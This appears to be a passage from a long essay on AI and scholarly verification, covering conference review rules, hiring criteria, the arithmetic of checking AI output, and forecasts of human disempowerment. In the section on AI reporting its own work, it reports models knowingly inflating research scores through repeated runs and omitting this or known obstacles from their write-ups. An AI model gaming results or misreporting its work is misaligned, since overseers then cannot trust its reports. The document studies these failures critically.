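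The evidence is thinner for people who write in one language and translate with AI. The chairs counted translation as a borderline but permissible use, and the program flagged none of the permissible uses in their tests. But they tested only ten samples of text. A program that wrongly flagged one in five translated passages would still make no mistakes on ten of them about 10% of the time. Authors who write in a plain text file and keep no old versions would also struggle to appeal, even if they had thought hard about their work.

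### What hiring committees should read

People write papers partly to get jobs, so a conference's rules may achieve little if universities still reward long lists of publications. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Omer Reingold (2026), a computer scientist at Stanford, warns senior colleagues against hoping that slightly different publication rules will let their work go on much as before. He calls this hope "bargaining", after one of the stages of grief. Clément Canonne (2026), who sits on STOC's committee, argues in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* that senior researchers owe their students a plan.

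Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) reports that a group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

Parts of Europe have used a similar limit for years. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, writes that every hiring committee she has served on asked applicants to attach three papers, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for worked this way. German and Dutch research funders, she adds, also judge people on a few selected works. Under such a rule, she argues, a new paper helps you only if it is better than your third best. Nobody gains by rushing out a weak AI-written paper to claim a result first, and the committee has time to read what it receives. Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has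 had stable employment.

Her argument was stronger when every paper took months. If AI lets an applicant produce 60 papers with little effort, the three that look best will often beat the best three from someone who wrote only four. The limit on its own therefore still rewards volume, though less visibly. The faculty group's second request, for a test of understanding, closes most of this loophole because applicants would have to learn the three papers they attach properly, though not the rest.

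The July 2026 date also affects people unequally. Committees can look at any number of older works, presumably because AI contributed less to them. A professor may have 40 older works, while a student who started research this autumn has none. The test of understanding therefore matters most for people at the start of their careers.

### Thirty minutes of conversation

Frank Calegari, who defended the release of the Riemann proof, would judge people by talking to them. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports that he thinks 30 minutes is enough to tell someone who mass-produces poor papers from someone with a clear idea of where mathematics should go. He criticises "lazy" committees that used to hire people for a single result, which an AI could now have produced. According to *Mathematik und KI*, on the Austrian site news.at, he wants committees to look for technical skill, breadth and vision.

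An interviewer can follow up a vague answer, which STOC's video doesn't allow. It is also hard for an applicant to use prompting software in a room with a whiteboard. But a department with 300 applicants would need 150 hours to interview each for half an hour, so it would interview only a shortlist, which it would still have to choose from the paperwork.

Interviewers can also mistake charm for understanding. IT之家 quotes Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, as saying that people with "rizz", slang for charisma, are in greater demand because they can explain what AI has found. That favors confident speakers, but a shy applicant might do better if interviewers sent the main topics in advance, allowed time to think and asked everyone the same opening questions.

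Calegari (2026) complains in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that mathematicians at every level have long been unable to explain why their work is interesting, even to people slightly outside their field. If he is right, a bad explanation is weak evidence that AI did the work. A committee that suddenly starts rejecting people for poor explanations will turn away some who proved everything themselves but were never taught to explain it. Calegari accepts that departments that hire this way have a duty to train their students to explain their work.

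Hiring committees should also warn students how they will be judged. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Amit Harlev (2026), a PhD student at Cornell, asks committees to state in this year's job listings which activities they will reward, rather than wait for the whole profession to agree. This takes a department almost no effort, and a student deciding between writing a fifth paper and spending a semester learning to lecture needs the information.

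Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes Weinreich's call for departments to reserve jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give more weight to AI-free papers in promotion. These mathematicians would probably understand their own work. But a committee can't verify that a paper is AI-free, and the rule would exclude someone who used AI and understood the result just as well.

### Credit for what AI couldn't do

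In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes giving authors no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Authors get credit for the rest, which might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. Since this rule applies whether or not an author used AI, nobody gains by hiding their use of it and reviewers don't need a detector. Calegari suggests, according to news.at, that mathematicians judge every paper as if AI had helped with it, which has the same advantage.

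It is hard to work out what AI could have done. A reviewer would have to give the problem to an AI and see how far it gets, but the way the problem is posed may be the author's main contribution. If the paper is already public, the AI may simply find it. What AI can do also changes with each new model, so a project that would have earned a student full credit in January could earn almost none by the time they finish it in June. A professor with a permanent job can take that risk much more easily.

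Guo's method also measures contribution, not understanding. By this standard, someone who spends a year mastering an AI's proof and can explain every step has contributed little. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, would reward that person. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. This would give people a reason to do the work that the Riemann proof still needs. But Guo already lists reorganising an exposition among the strengths of AI, so a written explanation may soon be no better evidence of understanding than a written proof. Institutions that adopt Sanderson's idea will probably also have to question the author.

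### What would count as success at STOC?

STOC will tell authors its decisions on February 1, 2027, and the speakers will give their talks in June. The clearest sign of success would be that nearly all of them can answer basic questions about their papers, which session chairs could record in a minute per talk. Most speakers could presumably answer such questions before STOC asked for videos, so the chairs would need a comparison, such as recordings of earlier years or a similar conference that didn't ask for videos.

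The videos should also predict how well authors answer questions in June, which the committee could check if reviewers rated each video they watched. This check would cover only accepted papers, since rejected authors don't speak, so the committee might also invite a few authors rejected for a poor video to a short call. If most of them could explain their work well, the video ratings were measuring nerves or accents.

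Withdrawals are informative for a similar reason, since some authors will have sent a paper but no video. It would be encouraging if reviewers sampled these papers and found them much weaker than the rest, and a bad sign if they found good papers by people who work alone or in a second language. The number of submissions is a poor measure of success, because even a sharp fall next year could mean that the rules had scared off careful authors along with careless ones.

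Since STOC introduced all five rules at once, it won't be able to tell which ones helped or hurt. In 2028 it could learn more by requiring reviewers to watch the videos for a random half of the papers, then comparing the two halves on reviewers' decisions, the time they spent, and how well the accepted speakers did. If the speakers who get stuck on a basic question had sent fluent videos, the committee should stop asking for recordings and spend the time on live questions.

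## Will the gap between AI output and human understanding widen?

Questioning authors, reviewing code and looking up citations all take time that someone has to pay for. As AI makes mistakes less often, reviewers find fewer per check, so each check becomes harder to justify. But AI also produces far more work than people did, so there can still be more mistakes in total.

### The arithmetic of checking

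As a rough rule, it pays to check a piece of work if

p × c × L > K

where p is the chance that the work contains a serious error, c is the chance that the checker catches it, L is the loss if nobody does, and K is the cost of the check. The figures below are invented to show how the rule behaves.

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each review costs $50. If 10% of the work contains an error, a review prevents $80 of losses on average, so it's worth doing. If AI cuts the error rate to 0.5%, a review prevents only $4 of losses. A review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 6.25%.

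Now suppose a company used to produce 100 pieces of work at the 10% error rate and now has AI produce 5,000 at 0.5%. The number of errors rises from 10 to 25. Reviewers used to catch eight of the 10, so two reached customers. Now all 25 do, because the company has no reason to review the work when checking all 5,000 pieces would cost $250,000 and prevent $20,000 of losses.

Customers may still be better off, because the combined cost of reviews and errors has fallen from $70 to $5 per piece of work. That is a very good trade if the extra work is useful, but if it consists of reports that nobody needed, the company has caused 23 more failures for almost no benefit.

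The company can do better by working out where the errors are. If half of the 25 errors are in 100 pieces that handle payments, the error rate there is about 12.5%, and each $50 review prevents $100 of losses on average. Meta's system for sorting code changes by risk uses similar reasoning. But someone still has to review a random sample of the supposedly safe work to notice if the AI gets worse, which is expensive when errors are rare. The other 4,900 pieces contain only 12 or 13 errors, so a review of 600 would probably find just one or two. It would cost $30,000, more than twice the roughly $12,500 of losses that all the errors in those 4,900 pieces cause.

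### Other people's losses and subtler errors

A company deciding whether to check will count its own losses first. Suppose that $900 of the $1,000 loss falls on the customer. Even at the 10% error rate, a $50 review then saves the company only $8 on average, so it skips a review that would have prevented an average of $80 of harm. Sanctions and liability can correct this by shifting the loss back to the company. But at the 0.5% rate, even a company that bore the whole $1,000 would skip the review, because the loss would have to exceed $12,500 for the review to save more than it costs. Penalties therefore do much more to make people check unreliable AI than to keep them engaged with reliable AI.

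The errors that remain will probably also be harder to spot, as has already happened with legal citations. Suppose a reviewer catches only 20% of them and spends $200 worth of time on each piece. At the 0.5% error rate, checking pays only if an error would cost more than $200,000. An error in a bridge or a new drug might cost that much, but an error in an ordinary change to a website rarely would. The reviewer would also find just one error in every 1,000 pieces she read, so she would get little practice and have little reason to keep concentrating.

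Automatic checks can make the work safer while giving the engineer even less reason to read the code. If an AI reviewer costs $1 per piece and catches half the errors, the company should run it on everything. The error rate then falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, which benefits customers but makes a human review worth half as much as before.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience and can't fall nearly as fast. So the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check widens. Profits increasingly go to those who can verify work or insure its results.

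This is convincing where only people can check results, but that varies between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that formal languages such as Lean have made results in mathematics much easier to validate. It predicts that AI will speed up other sciences at different rates, depending on how far each can remove its validation bottlenecks.

### More ideas than scientists can test

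*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, provides the best evidence that checking is becoming the bottleneck. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

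Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. Among those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

Someone who saves seven hours by using AI and spends a quarter of them checking its output still gains more than five hours. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen AI users, and it relies on their own estimates. People tend to have more ideas than they can test even without AI, so it would help to know how fast these backlogs were growing before AI.

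A backlog of untested hypotheses is also different from a lack of understanding. A biologist may understand why a protein might block a virus but lack the laboratory time, equipment and staff to find out whether it does. The gap in understanding appears when results come in faster than people can make sense of them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that this will happen with simulations and computer experiments, which need no laboratory.

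In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the size of this "verification tax" was one of the findings that surprised him most. He doesn't expect better models to remove it soon, because clinical tests, repeated experiments and expert judgment are central to science. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If that's true, they may be spending scarce laboratory time on the ideas they're least likely to learn from.

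Producing more can even hinder progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they consider, stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to write more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when the delay comes from a toll booth. Measures of scientific progress are very rough, but the comparison fits the survey fairly well.

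### Can AI help people catch up?

AI could also make its work easier to understand by explaining it, simplifying it and pointing out mistakes. It has made some progress on all three. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis became far shorter within a week, and a chatbot helped Terence Tao explain the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

Before STOC's 2026 meeting, its *Experimental Program* let authors send in a draft ahead of the submission deadline and receive comments, normally within 48 hours, from a version of Google's Gemini tuned to check mathematical rigour. Authors could revise the paper and send it in again. Only they and the organisers saw the comments, so a bad review couldn't hurt a paper's chances.

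Woodruff warns in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the tool sometimes lacked knowledge that specialists take for granted, so it might object to a step that was fine. Authors therefore had to decide whether each objection was right, which is hard to do without understanding the proof. Feedback like this is much better for keeping people engaged than a reassuring AI summary, although authors who hadn't written their own proofs could still paste the objections into another chatbot.

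The organisers asked authors to fill in a short feedback form. Such a form can show whether authors found the comments useful or discovered a mistake, but the organisers would have had to question them to learn whether they understood their own papers any better.

Measured gains in understanding come mainly from classrooms, as in Li and colleagues' trial at 19 universities. The students were learning material their teachers already understood, and the teachers could correct the AI. When AI produces a new result, there may be no such teacher. Most of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI gave them more access to insights from other fields, but people who learn from chatbots often misjudge how much they have learned.

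Researchers could test whether AI explanations help people understand AI output. They could give 60 mathematicians the same AI-written proof and let a random half study it with an AI that explains it and answers questions. An examiner would then ask everyone which steps would fail under different assumptions. If the group with the AI did much better, explanation could narrow the gap considerably.

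Even then, people might understand a shrinking share of what AI produces. Suppose they used to understand 90 out of 100 new results a year and, with AI's help, now understand 300 out of 5,000. They understand more than three times as many results, but the share has fallen from 90% to 6%. That is a great improvement for someone who wants to learn mathematics, but a problem for someone responsible for all 5,000 results.

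### When AI reports on its own work

People who can't read everything will depend on the AI's account of what it did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how misleading such an account can be. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each and asked them to invent a new way of training AI models. It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

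GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique didn't work. Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones, and their records show they knew the repeats would have this effect. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

The write-ups also described the new methods in impressive detail without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Owen and Bye say the accounts weren't directly untrue, but the omissions meant the researchers had to check each result themselves. They could do this well because they had the full records and a published method for comparison, which a manager with only a two-page summary would not have.

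OpenAI has found a similar problem in newer models. According to its November 2026 safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, such as a missing file that prevented a test from running. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the increase appeared in two tests and that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce it. The increase still shows that a model can become more capable while becoming less likely to disclose problems with its work.

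An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because there is no claim to check. The engineer at the payments company can rerun the tests if an AI tells her they all passed, but if it doesn't mention that the test for double charges never ran, she has to think to ask.

A second AI could ask on her behalf. Another experiment suggests this might work, but only if someone acts on the answers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. They found the writing so dense and heavily hedged that it often hid what the agents had done.

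The agents had also sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents mostly failed to fix the problems, and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Two papers are limited evidence, but they suggest that a company should send the AI reviewers' objections directly to a person, rather than let the agent that did the work summarise them.

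A misleading account does less damage when people can check the result another way, as they can with a formal proof. But if an AI describes an experiment badly, the reader may believe something false.

### Narayanan's forecast

Narayanan, who teaches at Princeton, expects people to keep an important role as AI improves. He and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says better models must first be turned into useful products, which people then begin to adopt. Organisations change how they work last, and this stage is the slowest. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. It took about 40 years to develop factories laid out around electric power, with new ways of training and hiring workers.

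Narayanan told Mounk that most office work resembles a sandwich with three layers. In software, people spend about a third of their time deciding what to build, a third writing and fixing code, and a third delivering it, which includes verifying, maintaining and being accountable for it. AI is shrinking the middle layer, but Narayanan says the outer layers have grown to fill the time saved, and that the number of software engineers is still rising even though AI writes most of the code.

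This is a useful description, but Amdahl's law limits output here too. If writing code took no time and engineers were as careful with the other two layers as before, they could produce only 1.5 times as much, while code at Anthropic rose eightfold. AI may write longer code for the same work, which would make the eightfold figure overstate the rise in output. Still, people can spend more of their day on verification while giving each piece of work much less attention.

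Mounk objected that the human layers might just reflect the current state of the technology. Companies like to have someone to blame for an outage, but a new company built around AI might organise itself without that person. Narayanan agreed that this is one of his main disagreements with his critics. He also makes an exception for a sudden break from past trends, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, though he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would put everyone out of work.

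### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to remove people from decisions step by step, without any AI trying to seize power. They observe that companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since a government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens has less reason to listen to them.

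A company that keeps strict control over its AI will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and this is the step in the argument that matters most for human oversight. At a 0.5% error rate, for example, a company that reviews everything pays $50 per piece to avoid $4 of losses, so a competitor could skip the reviews and charge less without being reckless. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes them less able to take the work back. Formal oversight may survive, but review board members might need even more AI to understand what they are reviewing.

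Each of these steps is plausible, but people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state only if all of them continued for a long time without effective resistance. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies made rich by AI could use their money to shape politics and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions that might stop them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the theory is too simple because it includes feedback that makes the danger worse but leaves out feedback that slows it down, such as public anger, political movements and conflict. People usually resist a slide towards disaster. The new court rules on AI and the mathematicians' declarations of 2026 are small examples of this resistance. Resistance can fail, though, so Jedlička's argument makes the future harder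 to predict but doesn't show that it will be safe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or take the decisions back. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if they lose that power and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, a company that lets AI approve every change may be in no danger if its staff could resume control next month.

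### Where the forecasts part

The speed of adoption can't settle the disagreement. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual and could take 40 years, as electrification did. A slow transition gives governments time to write rules and universities time to adapt their teaching, but a generation of engineers could also retire in that time without successors who can do their work.

The two sides disagree more directly about whether competition will eliminate human judgment as a cost or whether customers, courts and insurers will keep demanding it. Both could be partly right. In 2040, the law might require a person to approve every release even if she understands almost none of what she approves. Narayanan's outer layer would still exist, and the approver would be accountable, but people would have lost much of their influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

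The following observations would help to tell the forecasts apart.

| What to watch | Would favour Narayanan | Would favour gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that keep strict human review of risky work | They keep their customers and pay less for insurance | They lose business to companies that drop it |
| Time people spend on each high-stakes decision | Steady or rising | Falling, even where errors remain costly |
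| Objections by human reviewers | Often change what the AI does | Rarely change anything |
| Jobs for beginners | Recover in a new form | Keep shrinking as experts retire |
| Rules after a serious AI failure | Become stricter, and companies comply | Become looser under pressure from companies that rely on AI |

Current evidence is mixed. Courts and conferences have given people more duties, which fits Narayanan's view, but engineers seem to spend less time on each line of code and some employers have cut junior hiring. None of this is decisive, because a sensible company would also check less as its AI improved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly points out that deferring to AI isn't in itself a loss of power, and predicts that people will compete first against other people who use AI, and only later against AI working alone.

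A more direct test is whether people can still do the work without the AI. Every few months, the payments company could switch off the AI for one process and have staff run that process for a day. It would record how long they took to get going, how many payments failed and whether anyone could explain the rules the AI had been following. The company would have delegated the task and kept control of it if staff coped about as well each year. If they needed an hour to get going in the first year and a week by the fifth, the company would have lost control in a way its error rate would not show.
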